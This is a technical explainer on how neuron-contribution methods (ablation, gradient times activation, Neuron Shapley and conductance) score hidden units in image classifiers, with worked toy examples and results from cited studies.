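# Neuron-contribution methods for explaining a deep network's classification, and the cost of using them during training

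## What it means for a neuron to contribute to a classification

A neuron-contribution method gives each hidden unit in a neural network a number for how much it raised or lowered the score of a given class on a given input. Researchers use these numbers to explain single predictions, find units the network can do without, and flag inputs the network processes unusually. Most of the founding papers date from 2015 to 2020 and deal with image classifiers.

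The methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the closely related methods that score a network's inputs, such as pixels, instead of its hidden units. They cite a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a pixel or a unit to be absent.

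### Neurons, channels and logits

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In most image classifiers that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero if its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Each filter produces a channel, or feature map, with one activation per position. The neurons in a channel share their weights and respond to the same pattern in different places, so most contribution methods treat the whole channel as a single neuron. Some authors use "neuron" more narrowly. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026)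 call each weight a neuron, so switching off one neuron cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the unit working.

The last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit, which a further function converts to a probability. The forward pass computes everything from the input up to the logits. The backward pass works in the opposite direction, using the chain rule to find the derivative of one chosen output with respect to every activation and weight. A training step runs a forward pass and a backward pass on a batch of examples, then updates the weights once. Later in this report, the computation each method needs is compared with that of one training step.

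### Activation, sensitivity and contribution

People who ask which neurons mattered tend to confuse activation, sensitivity and contribution. Activation is how large a neuron's output was. Sensitivity is how much the class score would change if that output changed slightly, which the backward pass computes as a derivative. Contribution is how much of the actual score the neuron accounts for, compared with when it is absent.

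A neuron can respond strongly to something in an image and still have little to do with the label the network assigns. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog through ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, and ranked the neurons by activation. The most active neuron detects a ball, and the second most active detects a dog's head. When they selected feature maps by estimated contribution instead, the ball detector was no longer in the top five. Four of the five respond to features such as the dog's ears and head. The remaining one responds to white stripes with black strokes, which puzzled them until they loaded more sheepdog pictures and saw that sheepdogs have a white strip between their dark eyes.

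Sensitivity misleads in a different way. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second. But suppose the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Then the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The derivative is the right quantity for someone who wants to change the output, an attacker for example, and the wrong one for someone who wants to account for it. (Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global". Elsewhere "local" usually means "about one prediction", which covers both.)

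In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) tested 100 ImageNet photographs and found the same pattern as in the sheepdog example. They switched off filters of an Inception network one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. Activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with that fall. An averaged gradient, which measures sensitivity, had a correlation of 0.487, and gradient times activation, which estimates contribution, had one of 0.92. They warn that the test favours gradient times activation, because switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a coarse gradient.

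Newer evidence shows that a contribution score is not always a better guide than activation to which neurons matter, and that much depends on how the score is computed. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tested two models that handle images and text together. Masking the 1% of neurons with the highest mean activation reduced the models' performance by 8.9% and 12.0%, averaged over four tasks, while masking the top 1% by the paper's own contribution score reduced it by 18.4% and 21.9%. That score also accounts for which attention heads (the components that route information to the neurons) matter for the task. Without this step, the score did worse than activation, with reductions of only 5.3% and 8.2%.

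### A network with two hidden neurons

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show that the definitions can give different results. Its inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Later sections also use this network.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) = ReLU(1) = 1
- y = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1) = ReLU(1) = 1

Here y is the class score. Real logits have no ReLU applied to them, but the ReLU here represents the further nonlinear layers between most hidden neurons and the logits.

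The most direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is removal, also called ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero or another fixed value, reruns the rest of the network, and subtracts the new score from the old one. Setting h1 to zero gives y = ReLU(0 − 1 − 1) = 0, so h1 contributed 1 − 0 = +1. Setting h2 to zero gives y = ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2, so h2 contributed 1 − 2 = −1, meaning it lowered the score.

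Removal requires rerunning the network for every neuron. Gradient times activation avoids this by multiplying each neuron's activation by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. One forward and one backward pass give both numbers for every neuron. The derivative of y is +1 for h1 and −1 for h2, so the products are 3 × 1 = +3 and 1 × (−1) = −1. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses this product to approximate the effect of removal. It keeps only the product's size, so a neuron that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

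| | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | |
| Sensitivity | +1 | −1 | |
| Removal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | +3 | −1 | 2 |

Sensitivity and removal match here only because of the numbers chosen. The score to explain is 1, and neither pair of contributions adds up to it.

The two methods disagree about h1 because gradient times activation assumes that y changes linearly. At h1 = 3 the slope is 1, so a straight line would take y down to −2 by the time h1 reached zero, but y actually reaches zero at h1 = 2 and stays there as h1 falls further. For h2, y does follow the line all the way from 1 to 0, so the methods agree. Gradient times activation can also understate a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, and so is any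 score based on it, even though the input produced the entire rise.

Removal has its own problem, because the effect of removing one neuron depends on which others are present. Removing h1 lowers y by 1 if h2 is in place, but by 2 (from 2 to 0) if h2 has already been removed. The +1 in the table shows only the first effect. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, average over all such cases.

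Ancona and colleagues proved that removal and four gradient-based methods match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same result. Most classifiers compute their logits as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the choice of method starts to matter only one layer further back. Xu and Yang (2026) explain in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that removing one of the weights in this sum changes its class's logit by exactly the weight times the activation, and that these products plus the bias make up the whole logit.

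### Baselines and completeness

Every contribution is measured relative to a baseline, the reference input or activation that stands for absence. Completeness requires that the contribution scores add up to the output minus its value at the baseline; the literature on relevance propagation calls this conservation. If the baseline sets both hidden neurons of the small network to zero, then y = ReLU(−1) = 0, and a complete method's scores for h1 and h2 must add up to 1 − 0 = 1. The scores add up to 0 with removal and 2 with gradient times activation.

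Completeness means that the neurons' scores add up to a known total. Khakzar and colleagues rely on it to rank neurons from different layers in a single list. Completeness does not determine the individual scores, since +1 and 0 add up to the total of 1 here, and so do +5 and −4.

Changing the baseline can change the scores even when the network and the input stay the same. If the baseline is the input (1, 1) instead, then h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 1, so the total to distribute is 1 − 1 = 0. Removal now means setting h1 to 2 or h2 to 0, which again gives scores of +1 and −1. Multiplying each derivative by the neuron's difference from the baseline gives the same scores, so the two methods now agree, and both are complete. The gradient-based score of h1 has fallen from 3 to 1.

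Zero is the usual choice, and Khakzar and colleagues give a decent argument for it in ReLU networks. They reason that a positive activation marks a feature as present in the input, so zero is what the neuron would output if the feature were missing, and a neuron already at zero contributed nothing. But zeroing a neuron may give later layers a combination of activations they never received during training, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out for language models. For inputs, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that a black or grey patch looks empty to a person but still carries information for a network.

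There are several alternatives to setting a removed neuron to zero. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) holds the neuron at the activation it has under a reference input. Other methods use the neuron's average over a dataset or its value on some other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the constant that damages the model's performance least. The choice does not always matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated its experiments on language models with averages in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

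### One input or a whole class

All the scores so far are for one input. For a second input, (3, 1), the small network gives h1 = 4, h2 = 0 and y = 3, and removal gives h1 a score of +3 and h2 a score of 0. Averaging over the two inputs gives +2 for h1 and −0.5 for h2, which are crude scores for the class. A class profile similarly merges the scores or the critical neurons of many training inputs into one reference pattern. An expert whom Liu and colleagues consulted explained that such a profile is useful because a photograph of a panda's face will probably not involve the neuron that detects a panda's body, though that neuron matters for recognising pandas.

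Merging only works if the same neurons recur across inputs, and in language models they mostly do not. Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then looked for neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples. These made up a median of about 4% of each example's set. When the units were whole attention heads and layer blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the scoring method. Their models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, compared with 5,484 filters in the Inception network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, so channels in an image classifier may well recur more, but this is worth checking before building a class profile.

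### Post-hoc, learned and static analysis

A post-hoc analysis runs on a network whose weights no longer change. Removal and gradient times activation are usually post-hoc, though they can also be computed during training. A learned analysis runs its own optimisation to explain an input, for instance by adjusting a gate on every channel until as few open channels as possible preserve the prediction. It can also be post-hoc, since it trains the gates without changing the network's weights.

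In 2018 the sheepdog team approximated the contributions with gradients that they had to compute only once. In a 2020 paper, also titled *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, the team (Cao, Liu and colleagues) instead found the critical neurons by constructing and training a separate neural network. They report that neurons with similar roles can replace each other, which makes the selection partly random, and they added a constraint to reduce the randomness. By contrast, a formula such as gradient times activation gives the same scores every time.

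In program analysis, a static analysis examines code without running it, so its result does not depend on any particular input, while a dynamic analysis follows one execution. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and Guo, 2020) uses "dynamic" in this sense. Its tool, NNSlicer, compares each neuron's behaviour on a given input with its average over the dataset, then traces contributions back from the output. Writers on neural networks often use "static" more loosely, for any analysis of a frozen network, but in the program-analysis sense the contribution scores described here are dynamic because they depend on the input.

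A strictly static score would have to come from the weights alone, and a weight's size is a weak guide to its effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal changed accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at best, compared with the 10% or so expected from unrelated rankings.

### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

Much of the work on neuron contributions aims to detect inputs on which a classifier should not be trusted. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Liu and colleagues study a panda photograph that the network labels a monkey after changes too small to notice. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a handwritten digit given to a network trained only on CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and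 vehicles. None of the network's classes is correct for such an input, but the network may still pick one with high confidence.

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and two figures summarise how well the scores separate abnormal inputs from normal ones. AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If two abnormal inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the abnormal input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. If 30 of 100 abnormal images get past that threshold, FPR95 is 30%.

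AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a standard detector that uses only the logits, Xu and Yang list an AUROC of 0.876 and an FPR95 of 61% on OOD images that resemble the training data.

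## Neuron Shapley, an average over removals

If two neurons carry the same information and the next layer needs only one copy, removing either neuron leaves the class score unchanged. Both therefore get a removal score of zero, even though removing both ruins the prediction. Conversely, if one neuron raises the class score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, each looks important on its own, even though removing both leaves the score unchanged.

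Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 hardly affected the game score. But cutting just one of its connections, a loop from its output back to its input, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network, even though silencing the neuron also disables the loop. When they removed neurons in many different combinations and averaged the effects, neuron 0 ranked as the most important.

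Large language models show similar interactions. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while masking one, two and then three critical neurons. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three.

Other parts of a network can also appear to compensate for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer of a language model caused another to increase its effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components oppose the signal even before any removal, and that their opposition shrinks as the signal does. Of 81 neurons and similar units downstream of the signal in four language models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. On either account, the drop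 after a removal is smaller than the removed component's direct effect.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Applied to a network, it treats the neurons as players and averages over every combination of removals. Let V(S) be the class score, or any other measure of the output, when the neurons in the set S work normally and all others are absent. In a network of n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

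φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that excludes neuron i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets the same size as S. Each bracket is the change in V from adding neuron i to one partial network. The same value comes from switching the neurons on one by one, crediting each with the change in V it causes, and averaging each neuron's credit over all possible orders.

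The two neurons in the small network from the previous section can be ordered in only two ways. The value of y is 0 with both neurons absent, 2 with h1 alone, 0 with h2 alone, and 1 with both present.

| Order | h1 adds | h2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | 2 − 0 = +2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| h2, then h1 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 1, which is y minus its baseline value of 0, so the Shapley value is complete.

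Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. They justify the formula by three properties:

- Zero contribution: a neuron that never changes V, whichever other neurons are present, scores 0.
- Symmetry: two neurons that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Additivity: if V is the sum of two measures, a neuron's score is the sum of its scores for each. A neuron's score for average performance over many inputs is therefore the average of its single-input scores.

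No other way of dividing up V has all three. The proof writes V as a weighted sum of simple measures, each equal to 1 when every neuron in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. For each simple measure, neurons outside the group must score 0 and those inside must split the 1 equally. Additivity then determines the scores for V. In the small network, V is 2 times "h1 is present" minus "both are present", so h1 scores 2 − ½ = 1½ and h2 scores −½.

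If a network uses a spare neuron only when the main one isn't working, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, because either neuron alone is enough. Equal shares suit someone who wants to know what the network can rely on, but they are an odd explanation of one actual prediction in which the spare did nothing. *The Hydra Effect* also leaves open whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that takes over after a removal.

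### Estimating the scores

Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Trying all 2^17,216 subsets is impossible, so they estimate the scores with a three-part algorithm. Their V is accuracy on a random batch of 128 images, so a filter's score measures its contribution to the network's general performance, not to a single logit. To remove a filter, they fix its output at its mean over a set of validation images, and they do not retrain the network afterwards.

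1. **Sampled orderings.** Shuffle the filters, start from the full network and remove them in that order. The fall in accuracy when a filter goes is one sample of its contribution, and the average over many shuffles estimates its Shapley value.
2. **Early truncation.** Once accuracy falls below a set threshold, treat the network as dead and count all remaining contributions in that ordering as zero. Inception-v3 breaks down after losing about 10% of its filters at random, so this step skips more than 90% of the evaluations.
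3. **A bandit rule.** The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Keep a confidence interval for each filter, and go on sampling only those whose interval still contains the 100th-largest score. When no interval does, the top 100 are settled and the algorithm stops.

On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit rule needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Because of truncation, the algorithm measures contributions in Inception-v3 only while most of the filters are still in place, so the estimate contains little information about small subnetworks beyond the assumption that they are useless.

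Even with these reductions, the method takes tens of millions of forward passes. Newer estimators need far fewer evaluations, but they are for smaller problems. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the Shapley value depends only on the difference between V for a set and V for its complement. In the small network, those differences are 1 (both neurons minus neither) and 2 (h1 alone minus h2 alone). Half their sum is h1's Shapley value, 1.5, and half of what remains after subtracting the second from the first is h2's, −0.5. The estimator uses earlier evaluations to choose which pair of sets to try next, and it does best when a few thousand evaluations are enough, which is fewer than one per filter of Inception-v3. For whole networks, the 2020 method is still in use. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) applies the same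 three steps to ResNet-18, and LINe, an out-of-distribution detector, also selects neurons by Shapley scores.

### What removing the top filters did

Inception-v3's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the 10 with the highest scores cut it from 74% to 38%, removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 cut it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters did not change it.

To find filters that help recognise one class, Ghorbani and Zou set V to the share of that class's images that the network recognises, and set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. They show results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. In each case, removing the top 40 remaining filters badly damaged recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing 10 filters cut accuracy on the class to 20%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing the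 same numbers of filters chosen by conductance, a gradient-based method, cut it only to 64% and 40%. These figures are rough, since each class had 25 images for computing the scores and 25 for testing them. One of the top dumbbell filters responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because the two appear together in photographs.

The adversarial experiment changes V again, to the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images. A high score then marks a filter that the attack exploits but that contributes little to ordinary classification. Removing the top 16 filters cut the success rate of the original attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy. This is a weak defence, and Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which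 filters are gone can design a new attack. However, the success of attacks built on other networks fell by 37% on average.

Ghorbani and Zou also used negative scores to improve a SqueezeNet that predicts gender from photographs. They removed the filters that most reduced its accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and race. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss of accuracy on the network's original data.

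### Regularisation and larger models

How concentrated the contributions are depends on how the network was trained. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* using multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, the method behind the Space Invaders result. They released it as a general software package. The method averages over sampled orderings in the same way, but V can be a whole image or a vector of logits, and each neuron then gets a score for every pixel or logit.

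They trained thirty networks, each with 200 hidden neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. Ten had an L1 penalty on the weights (the sum of their absolute values), ten had an L2 penalty (the sum of their squares) and ten had neither. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced the regularised networks to chance accuracy, but the unregularised ones only to 50%. Removing the other 160 didn't harm the regularised networks and slightly harmed the rest. So regularisation had made the networks rely mostly on a few neurons, many of which helped recognise several digits.

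To measure the spread, they square each neuron's score, divide by the total of the squares, and compute the entropy of these shares as a fraction of its maximum. A value of 1 means all neurons contribute equally. The unregularised networks had higher values at every size tested. Weight size also correlated much more strongly with contribution under regularisation, especially L1. In unregularised networks of about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needs, the correlation was close to zero.

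Dropout, which switches off random units during training, seems to make a network less dependent on a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with half its filters dropped at random, and it withstood the loss of its best filters better than the first. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its accuracy.

The largest model that Dixit and colleagues analysed is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters by their count. They could handle it only by scoring much larger units, the subnetworks called experts. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts in each, which makes 256 players instead of billions. In each layer, a router picks two experts for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word). With 1,000 sampled orderings and weights compressed to 4 bits, the analysis took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor. On a set of maths word problems, removing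 one high-scoring expert did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-scoring ones. *SHAPE* (2026) later introduced a Shapley-style score, adapted to the combinations of experts that the router picks, for deciding which experts to prune.

### The objection from unnatural activations

The main objection to this approach, as with zeroing, is that later layers receive activations that never occur in normal use. A fall in accuracy may then mean that the neuron's information was needed, or only that its replacement disrupted the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. The Shapley value is particularly exposed to this problem because it removes many neurons at once. Shapley values for input features have the same weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives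 the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two, so changing one input alone produces a case that cannot exist.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that the problem is almost unavoidable when researchers replace neurons individually. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (r, r), which combines two natural values but is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc.

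Ghorbani and Zou replaced a removed neuron's output with its mean instead of zero, which preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that replacing channels with their means did more damage than zeroing them, at least in networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Optimal ablation* proposes using the constant that does the least damage. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, this reduced the loss for the median component to 33% of the loss under mean replacement and 11% of the loss under zeroing. Most of what the usual methods measured there was therefore spoofing. Using such constants for Shapley values would take a lot of computation, since the best constant for one neuron can depend on which others are missing.

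Another reply is that unnatural activations are often harmless. Grant and colleagues point out that a deviation doesn't matter if it has no effect on later layers, but is dangerous if it activates pathways the network never uses on real inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such dangerous cases in language models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for one type of intervention on a grammar task. Their test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal, as in the disc example. Their interventions also steer a model towards another answer instead of deleting hundreds of filters, so the low figures are limited evidence that Neuron Shapley's removals are harmless.

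The steep accuracy drops in Inception-v3 don't answer the objection either, because Ghorbani and Zou produced them with the same mean replacement that they used to compute the scores. A better defence is that the ranking can be right even when the scores are inaccurate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) makes this argument about compensation. A few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large error in their estimated effects rarely changes which ones rank highest. Neuron Shapley scores are just as uneven, so we can trust which filters rank highest more than the exact share of accuracy assigned to each.

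## Conductance, which accumulates gradients from a baseline to the input

Conductance gradually changes the input from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, whereas Neuron Shapley switches off parts of the network. A neuron's conductance is the part of the resulting change in the class score that passes through that neuron. Every activation along the way comes from running the intact network on an image, so later layers never receive the artificial combinations of activations that removing neurons produces. The intermediate images can still be unlike anything in the training data, to a degree that depends on the baseline.

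### Integrated gradients for inputs

Conductance builds on integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced for scoring inputs such as pixels. Let F be the class score, x the input and x′ the baseline. The method follows the straight line from x′ to x and gives input i the score

IG(i) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves from its baseline value. The gradient at x alone is zero if the class score has already levelled off, but the average includes the stretch where the score was still rising. The attributions are also complete, meaning that they sum to F(x) − F(x′). This is because the inputs' terms at each point on the line add up to the rate at which F is changing, and integrating that rate along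 the line gives the total change in F.

Any other path from x′ to x would also give complete scores. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can do this too. The Shapley value, for example, averages over all the paths that change one input at a time.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. *Axiomatic Attribution* calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

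### The share that flows through a neuron

Dhamdhere and colleagues divided each input's score among the neurons of a hidden layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of F with respect to an input is a sum with one term per neuron: the input's effect on the neuron times the neuron's effect on F. Keeping only the term for neuron h, and adding up over all inputs, gives the neuron's conductance:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

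In the small network, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), the values at a fraction α of the way along the line are h1 = 3α, h2 = α and y = ReLU(3α − α − 1) = ReLU(2α − 1). The output y stays at zero for the first half of the line, so changes in h1 and h2 there add nothing to their conductance. In the second half, the slope of y is +1 with respect to h1 and −1 with respect to h2. There h1 grows from 1.5 to 3, for a conductance of +1.5, and h2 grows from 0.5 to 1, for a conductance of −0.5. The sum is 1, as completeness requires.

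The formula also separates the inputs:

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| x2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conductance | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives x2 a score of zero, which is right in a sense, because y equals 2·x1 − 1 in the second half. But only the neuron scores show that x2 affects each neuron's contribution more than x1 does, and that its two effects cancel.

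These conductances equal the Shapley values from the previous section only by coincidence. If the constant in y were −1.5 instead of −1, the conductances would be +0.75 and −0.25, and the Shapley values would be +1 and −0.5.

Internal influence, the averaged gradient that Dhamdhere and colleagues used for comparison, leaves out the change in the neuron's value, so it can give a score the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron outputs −x and the network passes that value on unchanged. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

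### A shorter formula for the same quantity

As first written, the formula needs the derivative of each neuron with respect to every pixel at every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 images because their code "didn't scale very well". Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje then showed, in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, that those derivatives are unnecessary. As α increases, input i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′. By the chain rule, multiplying each input's rate by ∂h/∂xᵢ and adding up gives the rate at which h itself changes. The sum over inputs therefore disappears:

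Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

Conductance is integrated gradients with hidden activations in place of pixels. In practice, a program divides the line from the baseline to the input into n steps. At each step it multiplies the gradient of the network's output F with respect to a neuron's activation h by the change in h since the previous step, then adds up the products. One forward and one backward pass per step are enough for all the neurons in the layer, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n.

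The straight path in pixels usually becomes curved in activations because the layers in between are nonlinear. A similar method uses a straight line between the two sets of activations instead and can give different scores. In the small network, for example, if the baseline is (0.5, 0), h2 stays at zero for the first third of the path and then rises. Conductance gives +2 and −1, while the straight line between activations gives about +1.67 and −0.67. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, prefer the curved path because it lets them trace each neuron's contribution back to individual pixels.

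With a single step from a zero baseline, the small network's sum is gradient times activation, which gives +3 and −1. Two steps happen to give the exact answer, because the second begins where y starts to rise. Three steps give +2 and −0.67, and eleven give +1.64 and −0.55. These add up to 1.33 and 1.09, while the true total is 1, so the approximations are off by 0.33 and 0.09. The same check works in any network, since the true total, F(x) − F(x′), takes only two forward passes to compute.

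*Axiomatic Attribution* puts the number of steps at 20 to 300, but more steps don't always make the scores more useful. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons that differed most from the baseline and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. For the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 with 10 steps and 255.7 with 100. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation gave an error of 255.3, so averaging gradients had no advantage in this test. The researchers warn against generalising from this result.

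Placing the steps well can matter as much as adding more. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies conductance to models that rank documents and explains that a neuron's changes count only where the output is also changing. A refinement called Integrated Decision Gradients therefore places most of its steps where the output changes. In the small network, it would place few steps on the first half of the path.

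### The original experiments

In the removal test on ImageNet photographs described earlier, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the fall in the logit, well above internal influence but below gradient times activation. On a second network, which classifies the sentiment of reviews, the correlations were 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient times activation and −0.43 for internal influence. The negative correlation is an example of the sign problem in a real network. Removing neurons one at a time therefore gives no reason to prefer conductance to gradient times activation, which takes less computation.

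Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed several filters together, and had to remove an average of 3.7 of the highest-conductance filters to change an image's predicted label. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten removals, and none needed more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. They give no corresponding figure for gradient times activation.

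The feature-selection experiment is better evidence for conductance, because it doesn't involve removal. It used four sets of five classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two selected at random. For each class, Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged the filters' scores over about 30 images, kept the filters with the highest averages, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. This table gives the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on about 20 other images per class, combined over the four sets.

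| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance led clearly with five filters but only slightly with 20. The sets were small enough that a few images could change the order. For instance, internal influence was slightly ahead with 15 filters on the water vessels.

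In the sentiment network, almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. A search for filters through which the words "not good" had a large effect found three that handle negation. Across about 4,000 other sentences, these filters also had high conductance for phrases such as "if not memorable", with some errors.

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, average conductance over images to predict which of 48 pretrained models will do best on a new task, given a single unlabelled image from it. They measure how much each block of layers contributes on the new task, then compare this profile with the profiles for 20 tasks where they already know the models' rankings. Without labels there is no class score to explain, so they use the length of the vector into which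 the model converts the image. Their ranking score was 0.707 out of 1, compared with 0.616 for the best earlier method. But the underlying signal is weak, since the correlation between differences in profile and differences in accuracy was never above 0.13 in five models that they checked.

### The choice of baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a baseline with a class score near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. For image classifiers, it suggests a black image. More than one baseline can meet this condition, and the results can differ. In the small network, y is zero at both (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), but h1's conductance is +1.5 with the first baseline and +2 with the second.

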